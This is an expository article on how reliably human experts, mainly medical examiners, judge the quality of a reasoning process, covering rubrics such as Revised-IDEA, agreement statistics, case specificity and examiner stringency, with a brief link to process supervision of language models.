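# Can human experts reliably judge the quality of a reasoning process?

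## What does it mean to judge a reasoning process, and how is the judging tested?

Clinical reasoning is the way a clinician gathers and weighs findings to reach a diagnosis and a plan. For decades, medical schools and licensing bodies have tried to grade it separately from the diagnosis. Usually an examiner, who is also a clinician, watches the trainee or candidate work or reads an account of it. More recently, AI developers have begun to collect similar grades for the written reasoning of language models. Both groups depend on people being able to tell good reasoning from bad, and medicine has tested that ability for longer.

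An examiner who looks only at the diagnosis can pass a doctor who skipped a necessary test and fail one who was careful. Two patients with shortness of breath in Dutch hospitals illustrate this. One had an abnormal heart rate, but the doctor didn't order an electrocardiogram, which was needed to rule out a rhythm disorder. The patient had no such disorder, so the doctor didn't miss a diagnosis. The other patient had cryptogenic organizing pneumonia, a very rare lung disease that is hard to detect. The doctor missed it, and the patient was diagnosed a week later and then treated correctly. A specialist who reviewed the record found no fault in how the doctor had proceeded.

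Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues (2012), in *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm*, drew both cases from 247 records that four retired internists reviewed for them. The internists worked from an agreed list of the steps a doctor should take with a breathless patient. They counted as a fault any lapse in the reasoning that contributed, or could have contributed, to a diagnostic error. Their counts sort the records like this:

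| | Diagnostic error | No diagnostic error |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fault in the reasoning | 28 | 135 |
| No fault found | 6 | 78 |

The reviewers found faults in the reasoning in 163 records, but 135 of these (83%) ended without a diagnostic error. They found no fault in the reasoning that led to 6 of the 34 errors. Still, records with a diagnostic error averaged more faults than the others (4.7 against 1.9). The reviewers could see how each case had ended, which may have strengthened this link between process and outcome.

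### What counts as clinical reasoning

Judging a reasoning process requires deciding what counts as part of it, and specialists disagree about this. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* (Gordon, Rencic and colleagues, 2022) broadly describes clinical reasoning as the mental work by which clinicians observe, collect and analyse information and arrive at decisions and actions that suit the patient. Within that description, some researchers study an individual clinician's thinking. Others hold that reasoning emerges from the interaction between the clinician, the patient and the setting, and might test how well a trainee diagnoses when the patient is angry.

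Some tests treat reasoning as an outcome and score whether the diagnosis is accurate, while others treat it as a process and score how the trainee gathers data. The meaning of "judgment" also varies by field. Researchers in surgery have used it to mean respect for tissue, measured by the force a surgeon applies, whereas in nursing it has come to mean the result of reasoning. Gordon and colleagues do not think there is one correct definition, and ask only that people who build a test state which definition they are using.

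*Mapping clinical reasoning literature across the health professions* (Young, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), a survey by some of the same researchers, shows the scale of the confusion most clearly. Of the 625 papers they gathered, 37% used the phrase "clinical reasoning". The team also collected 110 other terms for it and could agree on how to classify only 65 of them. Early in the project, six pairs of reviewers each read seven papers to decide which ones belonged in the survey, and agreement within the pairs ranged from 14% to 71%. The team stopped and had every member write down a personal definition, and the definitions differed. The team members study clinical reasoning for a living, and papers are easier to discuss at leisure than a trainee's performance, yet they still had to pause their work to discover these differences.

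The choice of definition also changes the results. In *Guessing right* (Braun, Borrmann and colleagues, 2019), 148 German medical students worked through computer-based cases and justified each diagnosis in writing. Of 1,135 correct diagnoses, 80 (7%) came with a wrong explanation and 13 (1%) were guesses. In the Dutch records, by contrast, 135 (63%) of the 213 cases without a diagnostic error contained a fault.

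Much of that gap comes from what each team counted. Braun and colleagues looked for objective errors in the explanation, such as a misread electrocardiogram, and recorded a guess only when the student admitted to guessing. Zwaan and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold for faults and included omissions, such as a question about family history that the doctor never asked. After interviewing the doctors, they found that 12% of the faults whose cause they could classify were steps the doctors said they had taken but not written down. The settings also differed, since the students had the test results at hand, while the hospital doctors had to decide which tests to order. Neither 7% nor 63% is therefore a reliable estimate of how often right answers rest on bad reasoning.

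### Why anyone grades the process

Judging a process by something other than its outcome needs a reason, because outcomes are easier to define and harder to dispute. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005, reprinted from 1966) gives the classic reasons. Many things besides care affect how a patient fares, and some results take decades to appear. An outcome also depends on both what medicine can achieve and how well a particular doctor applied it. Even when care did cause a poor result, the result doesn't show where the care went wrong.

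That last point matters most for teaching. A trainee who hears only "wrong diagnosis" does not know whether to take a fuller history or learn to read a blood test. Licensing bodies, by contrast, must judge how a candidate will do with future patients, so a correct examination answer is useful to them only if the process that produced it will work again.

Luck can also affect how a decision is judged. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) describes a 48-year-old woman who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. The physician considered a bowel obstruction, discussed the options with her, and suggested trying a constipation remedy first to avoid the radiation, contrast dye and cost of a CT scan. She was to come back if the remedy failed. It failed, and a scan the next day showed a bowel obstruction from a hernia that needed surgery.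 If she had been constipated, most colleagues would have called the decision good practice.

When a panel of experts discussed whether the physician had made an error, most thought it depended on how likely a hernia had looked on the first day. If it had looked likely, the scan should have happened then, because an obstructed hernia needs rapid treatment. Waiting could be sound if a hernia had looked very unlikely. Judging the process this way requires experts to estimate how likely the hernia had looked after they have learned what happened.

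Donabedian acknowledged that assessments of process are "less stable and less final" than measurements of outcome, and that outcomes remain the ultimate check on whether care works. He argued for grading process because it may come closer to what we want to know, which is whether the doctor practised medicine properly.

AI researchers face the same choice. A language model can write out its steps before giving an answer, in text called a chain of thought. Developers can train the model only on whether its final answer is right, which is called outcome supervision, or on judgements of its individual steps, which is called process supervision. People may supply those judgements directly, or their labels may be used to train a second model, called a process reward model, which then scores steps in bulk. Judging the steps is attractive for much the same reasons as in medicine, since a model can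 reach a correct answer through two mistakes that cancel out, and many questions have no known answer to check against. But because the judgements are used in training, a model whose raters approve bad steps will learn to produce more of them. It is also uncertain how far the written text reflects what actually produced the answer, a property called faithfulness. A similar doubt applies to the German study, where students justified each diagnosis after they had the facts.

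### Reliability and validity

Researchers test a grading method for reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent a score would be across raters, cases and occasions. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of what it is meant to measure. Two examiners who both give high marks to long, confident write-ups and low marks to short ones will agree almost perfectly, even though neither has measured reasoning.

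Donabedian describes hospital research in which investigators asked staff and well-informed local people to rate the quality of care in a group of community hospitals. The opinions were consistent enough to rank the hospitals with apparently satisfactory reliability, and 89% of the answers rated the care "very good" or better. There was little evidence beyond the raters' own opinions that the ranking was right.

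Attempts to raise reliability can reduce validity. The standard remedy for disagreement is to specify in detail what raters should look for. Donabedian discusses one team of surveyors who refused to do this because they thought fixed criteria would penalise doctors who departed from routine for a good reason. Their two judges initially agreed on whether care was optimal in 78% of cases, and in 92% after reviewing their disagreements. The higher figure is weaker evidence of what a fresh judge would decide, because judges who have conferred are no longer independent.

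It is tempting to ask whether a test "is valid", and Gordon and colleagues call this a common mistake. Evidence of validity supports a particular use of a score with a particular group of people. Results that justify passing a medical student in a paediatrics course would not justify licensing a paediatrician to practise alone. They recommend, among other frameworks, one by the measurement specialist Michael Kane, which breaks the argument into a chain of inferences. Take a supervisor who questions a trainee about a patient's chart:

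- Scoring: the supervisor turns what the trainee said into a mark.
- Generalization: the mark comes to stand for how the trainee reasons about patients in that clinic.
- Extrapolation: it comes to stand for how the trainee reasons about outpatients in general.
- Implications: the programme lets the trainee make decisions without supervision.

Agreement between examiners bears mainly on the early links. A mark that every supervisor would agree on can still poorly predict how a trainee will do with the next hundred patients. Gordon and colleagues surveyed reasoning tests and found that few papers offered validity evidence or used an explicit framework for it.

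### Two ways to put a number on reliability

For marks on a scale, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored, with the rest coming from examiners and error. The closer the ICC is to 1, the better the marks separate strong candidates from weak ones. The ICC therefore depends on who sits the test, because the same amount of error produces a lower value when the people or objects assessed are much alike (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025, *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*).

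The intraclass correlation has several versions, which can give very different results. Suppose one examiner gives five candidates 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a harsher colleague gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The "consistency" version ignores the constant gap and equals 1. The "absolute agreement" version counts the gap as error and equals about 0.56. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise researchers to calculate the different versions and compare them, because a consistency value above the absolute one is a sign of systematic bias. If the marks are used only to rank candidates, this bias doesn't matter. But if the pass mark is 5, two of the five candidates would pass with the first examiner and fail with the second.

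For yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a step is sound, researchers mostly use kappa. It measures agreement beyond what chance would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. An invented example shows why correcting for chance matters. Two raters read the same 100 reasoning steps, and each passes 90 and fails 10. They agree on 84 steps. Two raters who assigned 90 passes and 10 fails at random would both pass a step 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11.

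The 84 agreements consist of 82 steps that both raters passed and 2 that both failed. Each rater also failed 8 steps that the other passed. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on the rare category separately. Here, the raters agreed on 2 failed steps out of an average of 10 each, or 20%. When errors are rare, overall agreement mostly reflects agreement on the sound steps, even though the raters were looking for errors.

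A low kappa can result from a batch of steps with few errors as well as from poor raters. If the same two raters had each marked 50 steps as "fail" and still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa 0.68. Some researchers set chance agreement at 0.5 regardless of how often raters say "fail", which would give 0.68 for the original example too. A kappa reported without the underlying counts is therefore hard to interpret.

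The Dutch record review shows the same pattern in real data. To check their reviewers, Zwaan and colleagues had two of the four internists independently read each of 25 records. The pairs agreed 88% of the time on whether the patient had come to harm, but harm was uncommon and kappa was only 0.34. They agreed 84% of the time on whether the diagnosis was correct, with a kappa of 0.51, and 76% of the time on whether the reasoning contained any fault, with a kappa of 0.28. With 25 records these figures are very rough, and the 95% interval for the last kappa runs from 0.00 to 0.76.

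Even that 0.28 comes from an easier task than grading reasoning step by step. Two internists counted as agreeing if both found some fault in a record, even if they had different faults in mind. The researchers could not calculate agreement on what the faults were because the number of possible faults was unlimited.

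## How closely do medical examiners agree on the same piece of reasoning?

The Dutch internists, who could find fault with anything in a whole hospital record, agreed with a kappa of 0.28. Most examiners mark a single note, conversation or exam paper, usually with a scoring sheet that lists what to look for, and they tend to agree better. Three physicians who had helped write their scoring sheet reached an ICC of 0.84 on the same trainee notes. With looser scoring sheets the figures are nearer 0.5 or 0.6, and in one group of very similar candidates a comparable figure fell to 0.2.

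### Making reasoning visible

Examiners cannot observe a doctor's thinking directly, so they need some record of it. In *Clinical reasoning assessment methods*, Daniel, Rencic, Durning and colleagues (2019) reviewed 377 articles on testing medical students and doctors and sorted the methods into 20 groups. Some methods need no judgement from the marker because the answer key exists beforehand. These include multiple-choice questions and the script concordance test, in which candidates say how a new finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis.

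Other methods depend on an examiner. The easiest is to read the note that a trainee has already written about a patient. In a case presentation, the trainee describes the patient aloud to a supervisor and argues for a diagnosis. In an oral examination, the examiner questions the candidate and can follow up on a vague answer. An examiner can also watch a trainee with a patient, but must then infer much of the reasoning from what the trainee does.

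In chart-stimulated recall, the examiner reads the trainee's note on a real patient and then asks what the trainee was thinking at the time. This takes 25 to 35 minutes per patient. Daniel and colleagues report that the interview brings out information that the chart lacks, and that investigators with six months of training reached only moderate agreement when they marked the charts alone.

### Marking a note with IDEA

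Agreement is best documented for written notes, and many of the figures come from one family of tools, called IDEA. The name stands for the parts of a note that the tool covers: the interpretive summary of the patient's problem, the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain it), the explanation of the leading diagnosis, and the alternatives. Its developers built it for the notes that medical students write when a patient is admitted to hospital, and in one study they had 22 trained raters use it.

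*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) gives the resulting ICCs as 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. These three skills do not correspond to the four letters, because the full tool also covers the history, the examination and the plan. Even at 0.64, about a third of the variation in marks came from the raters and from error. That level of reliability is acceptable for giving a student feedback but weak support for failing one.

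Schaye, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, thought the scale was the problem. Raters marked each of the four parts on a three-point scale that didn't describe what a note had to contain to earn each mark. Four physicians at a New York medical centre set out to write those descriptions: a chief resident, two hospital generalists and a cardiologist, all with experience in teaching or assessing reasoning. Over three rounds, they read 90 notes by doctors in specialist training, compared their marks, discussed disagreements and revised the wording.

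The result, Revised-IDEA, gives up to 10 points. Here is an invented note to try it on:

> A 68-year-old man with high blood pressure and a previous heart attack has had three days of worsening shortness of breath, with signs of volume overload. Acute heart failure is most likely, given his swollen legs and the fluid on his chest X-ray. Pneumonia is less likely because he has no fever.

| Part of the note | How it earns points | What the invented note contains | Points |
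|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary (0–4) | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and medical terms that interpret the findings | High blood pressure and heart attack; shortness of breath; three days; "volume overload" | 4 |
| Differential diagnosis (0–2) | One point if it is only implied, vaguely named or implicitly ranked; two if it is explicit and explicitly ranked | Heart failure "most likely", pneumonia "less likely" | 2 |
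| Explanation of the leading diagnosis (0–2) | One point for one objective finding, two for two or more | Swollen legs; fluid on the X-ray | 2 |
| Explanation of an alternative (0–2) | One point for one objective finding, two for two or more | No fever | 1 |

The note scores 9, above the 6-point threshold that the four physicians set for high-quality documentation. Only 53% of the 252 real notes in their study reached that threshold. Trainees averaged 3.37 out of 4 on the summary but only 0.49 out of 2 on the alternatives.

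Most of the marking is now counting, which leaves raters less room to differ. They could still disagree about whether the absence of a fever is an objective finding, or whether one mention of a symptom counts towards two parts. The tool's rules cover some of these cases. For example, if the writer has not clearly tied a finding to either the leading diagnosis or an alternative, it can count for one of them but not both. The drawback of counting is that a decisive finding and a weak one get the same point.

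### How far the 0.84 can be trusted

Three of the four physicians marked 50 notes with the finished tool, and their ICC was 0.84 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.90). In the first round, when the team used the original IDEA, the ICC was 0.55. The new descriptions may not account for the whole difference, because by the end the raters had also worked through 90 notes together and argued about the hard ones. The size of the improvement is also very uncertain, since the first-round ICC came from only 15 notes and its interval ran from −0.08 to 0.84.

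Schaye and colleagues also gave faculty from outside the panel a 15-minute overview of the tool and found that they used it "with ease". But examiners can find a form easy to use and still fill it in differently, and the study reports no ICC for these faculty.

*Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. Two raters marked 76 notes at New York University, and three raters, two of them local, marked 20 notes at the University of Cincinnati. The team left out the summary and merged the two explanation scores into one. The ICC for the differential diagnosis was 0.83 at both places, and for the explanation it was 0.77 in New York and 0.84 in Cincinnati. The Cincinnati sample is small, and its intervals range from about 0.7 to above 0.9. The team calculated the ICC to assess consistency between raters.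 If they used the "consistency" version, a constant gap between a hard marker and a lenient one would not have lowered it.

*Documentation of Clinical Reasoning in Admission Notes of Hospitalists* (2019) tested a different tool, a nine-item scoring sheet, on notes by hospital physicians in Maryland and also found an ICC of 0.83. Ranking the tools by these figures would be unwise because the notes, writers and raters all differ. Gordon and colleagues found that studies in this field reported their methods so inconsistently that it hindered any comparison of the tools. Still, several groups have shown that physicians using a detailed scoring sheet can give the same note similar scores.

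### Agreement about what the note contains

The New York panel did not have the patients' full charts, so the physicians marked whether a note demonstrated reasoning and did not judge whether the reasoning was accurate. Suppose the chart of the man in the invented note also records recent surgery and a painful, swollen calf, which together should raise suspicion of a blood clot in the lungs. The note mentions neither, so it overlooks a dangerous possibility, but all three raters could still agree perfectly and give it 9 points. Schaye and colleagues expected supervisors who know the patient to check accuracy too, but the 0.84 does not measure agreement on that harder judgement.

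Raters can just as easily agree on a score that is too low. A second doctor might see the same man, consider the clot, rule it out, and write only, "Short of breath, likely cardiac. Start diuretic, get echo." This note would earn 2 points, one for the main complaint and one for a differential diagnosis given only as a category. The raters would again agree, but they would give the doctor who reasoned better a far lower score. Some doctors in the Dutch study said they had left steps out of their records.

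Students earn the fourth point for the summary by using terms such as "monoarticular", which means that the problem affects a single joint. Teachers value these terms because using them shows that a student has turned a patient's story into something a doctor can compare with known diseases. *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students' clinical reasoning* (2025), a review of how researchers study students' reasoning, found that 21 of the studies it reviewed (55%) assessed the use of key concepts and professional vocabulary. Raters can easily agree on whether a student used a term, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the student would have reasoned any worse without it.

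Jiang and colleagues therefore describe Revised-IDEA as a measure of how well someone has written down their reasoning. They point out that such tools generally assume that what people write or say meaningfully reflects how they reasoned. High agreement between raters cannot test that assumption, because they all read the same account.

### Asking for the reasoning aloud

If notes leave out too much, supervisors can have trainees explain their reasoning. A team of teachers assembled by the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine built the Assessment of Reasoning Tool for this purpose. A supervisor listens to a trainee present a patient and marks whether the trainee gathered information with possible diagnoses in mind, summed up the problem, ranked those diagnoses, chose sensible tests or treatment, and showed awareness of his or her own thinking. For most of these five items, the supervisor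 chooses one of three described levels of performance.

The developers had planned an item on whether the trainee selected the right "illness script", the mental picture a doctor holds of how a disease usually looks, but dropped it when they realised that teachers could not identify that step by listening. In *Assessment of Clinical Reasoning During a High Stakes Medical Student OSCE*, Siegelman, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) adapted the tool to mark the written notes of 136 students in a pass-fail examination. They removed the item on awareness of one's own thinking because a note could not show it. The examiners had helped to develop the adapted tool, trained on it and met every two weeks to keep their marking aligned, but Siegelman and colleagues still list better agreement between raters as work to be done.

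The developers later rebuilt the Assessment of Reasoning Tool as 15 items on five-point scales, and 152 faculty members each used the new version to rate two videos of trainees presenting patients. Scores on items within each of the five areas tended to correlate, and the scores matched the same rater's overall impression. This is evidence that the new version is internally consistent, but only weak evidence that two teachers would give the same presentation the same score. A rater who is impressed by a fluent speaker may score every item higher, which would also make the scores consistent.

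*Assessing clinical reasoning in the OSCE*, a British study by Régent, Thampy and Singh (2023), tested agreement on spoken reasoning more directly. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, students move between simulated patients while examiners mark them. The study added an eight-minute "oral debrief", in which students explain their conclusions to an examiner right after questioning a patient. Régent, Thampy and Singh scripted and filmed six debriefs about a patient with abdominal pain. Two showed a failing student, two a satisfactory one and two an excellent one. Sixteen examiners with no specific training on the scoring sheet marked three videos each.

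The researchers calculated kappa only for whether a student was competent or not yet competent, not for finer distinctions. The examiners' agreement was fair to good for the three parts of the scoring sheet (kappas between 0.21 and 0.80 on the researchers' scale) and good for the overall judgement (0.61 to 0.80). The seven academics who had written the scoring sheet agreed more closely, with good to very good agreement throughout. As with the New York panel, the people who made the sheet may understand it in ways that are not written down.

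The 16 examiners agreed least on the two failing students, the cases where agreement matters most in a licensing examination. Régent and colleagues suggest that a well-known reluctance to fail students may have contributed. This is worrying because the scripts were meant to make the levels of performance distinct. Real students near the pass mark would presumably be harder to judge.

Filming the debriefs also removed a source of disagreement present in live examinations. Oral debriefs are meant to let the examiner probe, and several of the 16 thought the wording and tone of the filmed examiners' questions had affected the students' answers. In a live examination, two examiners who question the same student separately will hear somewhat different reasoning before either gives a mark.

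The 16 examiners thought aloud as they marked, which gives some idea of what they judged. They looked for students who separated relevant findings from irrelevant ones, justified their priorities and kept the patient's safety in mind. They also compared the student's list of diagnoses with their own, and those who knew less about the topic found it hard to tell whether the reasoning was sound. Fourteen considered the debrief a direct test of clinical reasoning, while two thought it reflected presentation skills more. Half of the examiners found it difficult to mark without having seen the student question the patient, because they had to guess whether the student had asked what he or she claimed.

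### Why similar candidates lower the figures

Watching the student question the patient would settle that doubt. Fürstenberg, Helm and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing clinical reasoning in undergraduate medical students during history taking*, built an eight-item scale for rating the reasoning students show as they do this. Its items include asking questions in a logical order and summarising what the patient has said. Two of the researchers tried the scale on 10 videos and agreed on 91% of their marks, but the ICC for the whole scale was only 0.54.

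Both figures can be right, because the ICC depends on how much the candidates differ. In an invented example, two raters each mark 10 students on a single item scored out of 5. They agree on nine students and differ by one point on the last. The ICC is about 0.98 if the marks are spread evenly from 1 to 5, but only about 0.64 if nearly everyone gets a 4 and the rest get a 3.

Something similar may have happened with the real scale. Across all 325 videos in the main study, the average total was 29 out of 40 with a standard deviation of about 3, so most students scored close together. The pilot was too small to show whether this happened, and the researchers do not explain whether marks one point apart counted as agreement. One of the two raters then marked all 325 videos alone. Every comparison between students therefore depends on one person's judgement, and the pilot is only modest evidence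 that another rater would have ranked the students in the same order.

A Canadian study of physical therapists shows the effect of similar candidates more clearly. In *Validity of a new assessment rubric for a short-answer test*, Yeung, Kulasagarem and colleagues (2016) gave 16 qualified therapists and 14 final-year students a mock certification paper with 16 written-answer questions about one patient. Eight experienced examiners each completed a 20-minute online training module, then marked the answers in pairs on 45 five-point items.

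The team ran a generalizability study, which divides the variation in scores among candidates, examiners, questions and their combinations. It gives a coefficient from 0 to 1 that can be read much like an ICC. The coefficient was 0.75 for all 30 candidates together, 0.66 for the therapists alone and 0.20 for the students alone, with the same scoring sheet and pool of examiners each time. The students' coefficient was lower because real differences between individuals made up only about 1% of the variation in their scores, compared with about 17% among the therapists. The students had little of the specialist training that the exam was meant to test. The 0.75 is therefore not good evidence that a school could use the exam to rank its own students.

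The same analysis detected no overall tendency for some examiners to mark harder than others. But about 13% of the variation came from examiners ranking the candidates differently on particular questions, and another 24% came from differences on single items mixed with unexplained error. Two examiners can therefore be equally strict on average and still disagree about who answered a particular question better.

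### Do experts value the same things?

A shared scoring sheet can hide disagreement about what to reward, because everyone follows the same criteria. Gauthier and Lajoie (2013), in *Do expert clinical teachers have a shared understanding*, asked what experienced teachers would reward without one. Five internal medicine specialists at one Canadian medical school solved three computer-based cases while thinking aloud. Each later reviewed a diagram of their own solution and picked out the elements that mattered for judging a student, such as a symptom, a test or a diagnosis considered along the way.

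The teachers had solved the cases quite differently, ordering between 12 and 20 tests per case with only two in common, but they picked out much the same elements of good reasoning. Depending on the case, 79% to 88% of the elements they selected were chosen by at least three of the five. They agreed less about which pieces of evidence best supported the final diagnosis, where the figures were 42%, 55% and 78%. Three out of five is a weak standard for consensus, and the percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. The teachers were also judging their own solutions, so the results do not show that they would have given a student the same mark.

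In one case, the patient had a pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour that releases adrenaline-like hormones and can cause palpitations, sweating and flushing. Four teachers gave that diagnosis. The fifth initially thought of it too, but argued that panic attacks were much more likely because the tumour is so rare, and submitted that instead. This teacher still considered many of the same elements important as the other four did. An examiner who marked only the answer would have failed this respected specialist despite that overlap in reasoning.

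Gauthier and Lajoie also asked the five teachers to sort their chosen elements into critical, necessary and merely useful. They expected the closest agreement on what was critical, but no more than two teachers rated the same element critical. The teachers shared a sense of what belongs in good reasoning but didn't agree on what matters most.

Adding up points on a scoring sheet requires deciding how much each part should count. Revised-IDEA gives 4 of its 10 points to the summary, on the grounds that summing up a patient's problem is an essential skill in itself. Suppose one trainee earns all 4 points for the summary and 1 each for the differential diagnosis and the explanation of the leading diagnosis. Another earns 1 for the summary and 2 for each of the other two parts. Neither explains an alternative diagnosis. The first trainee scores 6 and reaches the standard, while the second scores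 5 and misses it. If the summary counted for half as much, the second trainee would score higher, 4.5 to 4. Raters can agree on every point under either weighting, so a high ICC doesn't show which weighting is better.

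## How many cases and examiners does a dependable verdict need?

Doctors who reason well about one patient often do much worse with the next, so examiners can agree closely about one note and still misjudge the doctor who wrote it. An exam usually needs at least three or four hours of testing, across a dozen or more cases and several examiners, to reach a verdict that would hold with different cases and examiners.

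### Dividing up the marks

A generalizability study splits the variation in marks by source. Suppose a medical school runs one on an oral exam and scales the total variation in single marks to 1. The numbers are invented:

| Source | What it means | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Some candidates do better than others across cases in general | 0.25 |
| Candidate-by-case | Each candidate does better on some cases than on others | 0.45 |
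| Examiner and residual | Examiners mark differently, and chance plays a part | 0.30 |

The school wants to know only about the first source. Averaging over several marks shrinks the other two. If new examiners mark each case, the coefficient is:

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.45 / cases + 0.30 / (cases × examiners per case))

| Cases | Examiners per case | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.45 + 0.30) | 0.25 |
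| 1 | 5 | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.45 + 0.06) | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.06) | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.045 + 0.03) | 0.77 |

The second and third rows both use five marks per candidate, but the coefficient is nearly twice as high when those marks come from five cases. Extra examiners on the same case reduce only the last term, so even an unlimited number could not raise the coefficient above 0.36 (0.25 / 0.70). An extra case with its own examiner reduces both error terms. Twelve cases would raise this exam's coefficient to 0.80, which many specialists treat as the minimum for important decisions.

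Adding a case helps more than adding an examiner here because each candidate's performance varies so much from case to case. If this candidate-by-case variation were zero, a second examiner would help exactly as much as a second case.

Changing examiners between cases also matters. Suppose 0.10 of the last 0.30 comes from each examiner's fixed tendency to mark harshly or leniently. If one examiner marks all ten of a candidate's cases, and other candidates get other examiners, that 0.10 no longer averages out and the coefficient falls from 0.77 to 0.60.

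Agreement between examiners can hide how much a verdict depends on the case. Suppose five examiners mark the same single case and the school asks only how consistent their average is. The examiners cannot tell a strong candidate from one who was lucky with the case, so both differences count as real: (0.25 + 0.45) / (0.25 + 0.45 + 0.06) = 0.92. The same verdict's coefficient for other cases is only 0.33. The 0.84 for the Revised-IDEA scoring sheet also measures agreement on particular notes.

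In the generalizability study *Exploring assessor cognition as a source of score variability* (Roduta Roberts, Cook and Chao, 2020), 95 occupational therapy students each summarised one client's case for two assessors. Differences between students were the largest source of variation in scores, but with only one case per student, the study could not show how much of those differences would carry over to another client.

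### Why one case predicts the next so poorly

The 0.45 in the invented exam represents case specificity, the finding that doing well on one case only weakly predicts doing well on another. Researchers found it while trying to measure reasoning. In the 1960s, test developers wrote patient management problems, paper simulations in which a candidate read a patient's complaint, chose what to ask and which tests to order, and earned marks for each action. The total was meant to measure how well the candidate reasoned in general.

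Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2019) recount in *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* that scores on different problems correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.2. Experts also took different routes through the same problem and disagreed about how much credit each decision deserved. If we treat those correlations as the reliability of a single problem, a test would need between 16 and 36 problems to reach a reliability of 0.80.

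*Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, 1978), a collection of early studies of doctors at work, reported that competence may be specific to the problem and that no general method of reasoning guaranteed even adequate performance across a field. The usual explanation is that each problem calls for different knowledge. A student who has just worked on a heart ward may reason expertly about chest pain but struggle with a rash. Norman, Tugwell and colleagues set out to test this explanation in *Knowledge and clinical problem‐solving* (1985). But knowledge of the disease can't be the whole explanation, because *Clinical Reasoning*, a 2016 overview, reports little consistency even between problems with the same diagnosis.

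The case may not be the right unit to count. *How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) analysed three Canadian exams taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each exam had about 35 short written cases, with questions on the key steps in gathering data, diagnosing or treating. About 80% of the error came from inconsistency between questions within a case, and relatively little from differences between cases. For example, a student might pick the right test for a patient and then the wrong treatment. For a fixed amount of exam time, reliability was lowest with one question per case and highest with two or three, although it ranged only from 0.54 to 0.58.

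Kreiter and Bergus, in *Case Specificity*, ask whether candidates' inconsistency from case to case is partly measurement error, since measures of clinical skill are imprecise. This possibility is hard to dismiss because most exams give each candidate a case only once, so a lapse of attention looks the same as a gap in knowledge. Using more cases will average out either one, but a teacher who wants to help the student would need to know which it was.

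Schauber, Hecht and Nouns write in *Why assessment in medical education needs a solid foundation in modern test theory* that 60% to 70% of the variation in marks often remains unexplained. Some specialists have used findings like this to argue that medical competence is not a stable trait that a test could measure. Schauber and colleagues reply that case specificity is no evidence against statistical models in general, and that such models let anyone trace and challenge a decision about a candidate. In practice, adding cases does produce a reliable ranking, which could not happen if candidates had no general ability at all. This supports a modest version of their view.

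### Hawks and doves

Some of the variation due to examiners is stable. Doctors call examiners who consistently mark harshly "hawks" and those who consistently mark leniently "doves". The technical term for this tendency is stringency. An examiner's average mark doesn't reveal stringency, because one who gives low marks may have met weak candidates.

McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, solved this problem for PACES, the clinical exam for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. They used every sitting from June 2001 to March 2004, which gave them 10,145 candidates, 1,259 examiners and 142,030 marks. (They counted a doctor who resat the exam as a new candidate.)

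Each candidate completes seven tasks, such as examining a patient's heart, taking a history or handling a difficult ethical conversation. Two examiners watch each task and each give a mark from 1 (clear fail) to 4 (clear pass), without conferring. The 14 marks add up to between 14 and 56, and the pass mark was 41. Because both examiners see the same performance, a consistent gap between their marks must come from the examiners.

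A gap between two examiners' marks shows only which of them is harsher. But if A has worked with B, and B with C, then A and C can be compared even if they have never worked together. Chess ratings use the same principle. The chain has to connect every examiner, which is difficult when they work at different centres. When McManus and colleagues tried using only two consecutive sittings, the examiners formed 19 unconnected groups.

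With the full set connected, they fitted a multi-facet Rasch model. It treats each mark as the result of four quantities on a common scale:

log-odds of a given mark = candidate's ability − difficulty of the task − difficulty of earning that mark − examiner's stringency

The standard deviation was 0.87 for candidates, 0.33 for examiners and 0.10 for tasks. A candidate with a 50% chance of a "pass" rather than a "fail" from an average examiner would have about a 42% chance with an examiner one standard deviation harsher. Most examiners were near the middle of the range, so hawks and doves are two ends of a continuum rather than separate groups.

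Examiners' stringency also persisted over time. McManus and colleagues estimated it separately for earlier and later sittings, which had different candidates and pairings. Among examiners who had marked at least 200 candidates, the two estimates correlated at 0.60. Examiners who had marked more candidates were very slightly harsher (a correlation of 0.08). This may be because experience makes examiners stricter or because strict examiners volunteer more often.

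Squaring the standard deviations gives the shares of variance that later papers often quote: 87% from candidates, 12% from examiner stringency and 1% from tasks. When the team adjusted every total for stringency and task difficulty, 95.9% of pass/fail results stayed the same. Of the remaining candidates, 263 who had failed (2.6% of the total) would have passed, and 156 who had passed (1.5%) would have failed.

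### What the 87% leaves out

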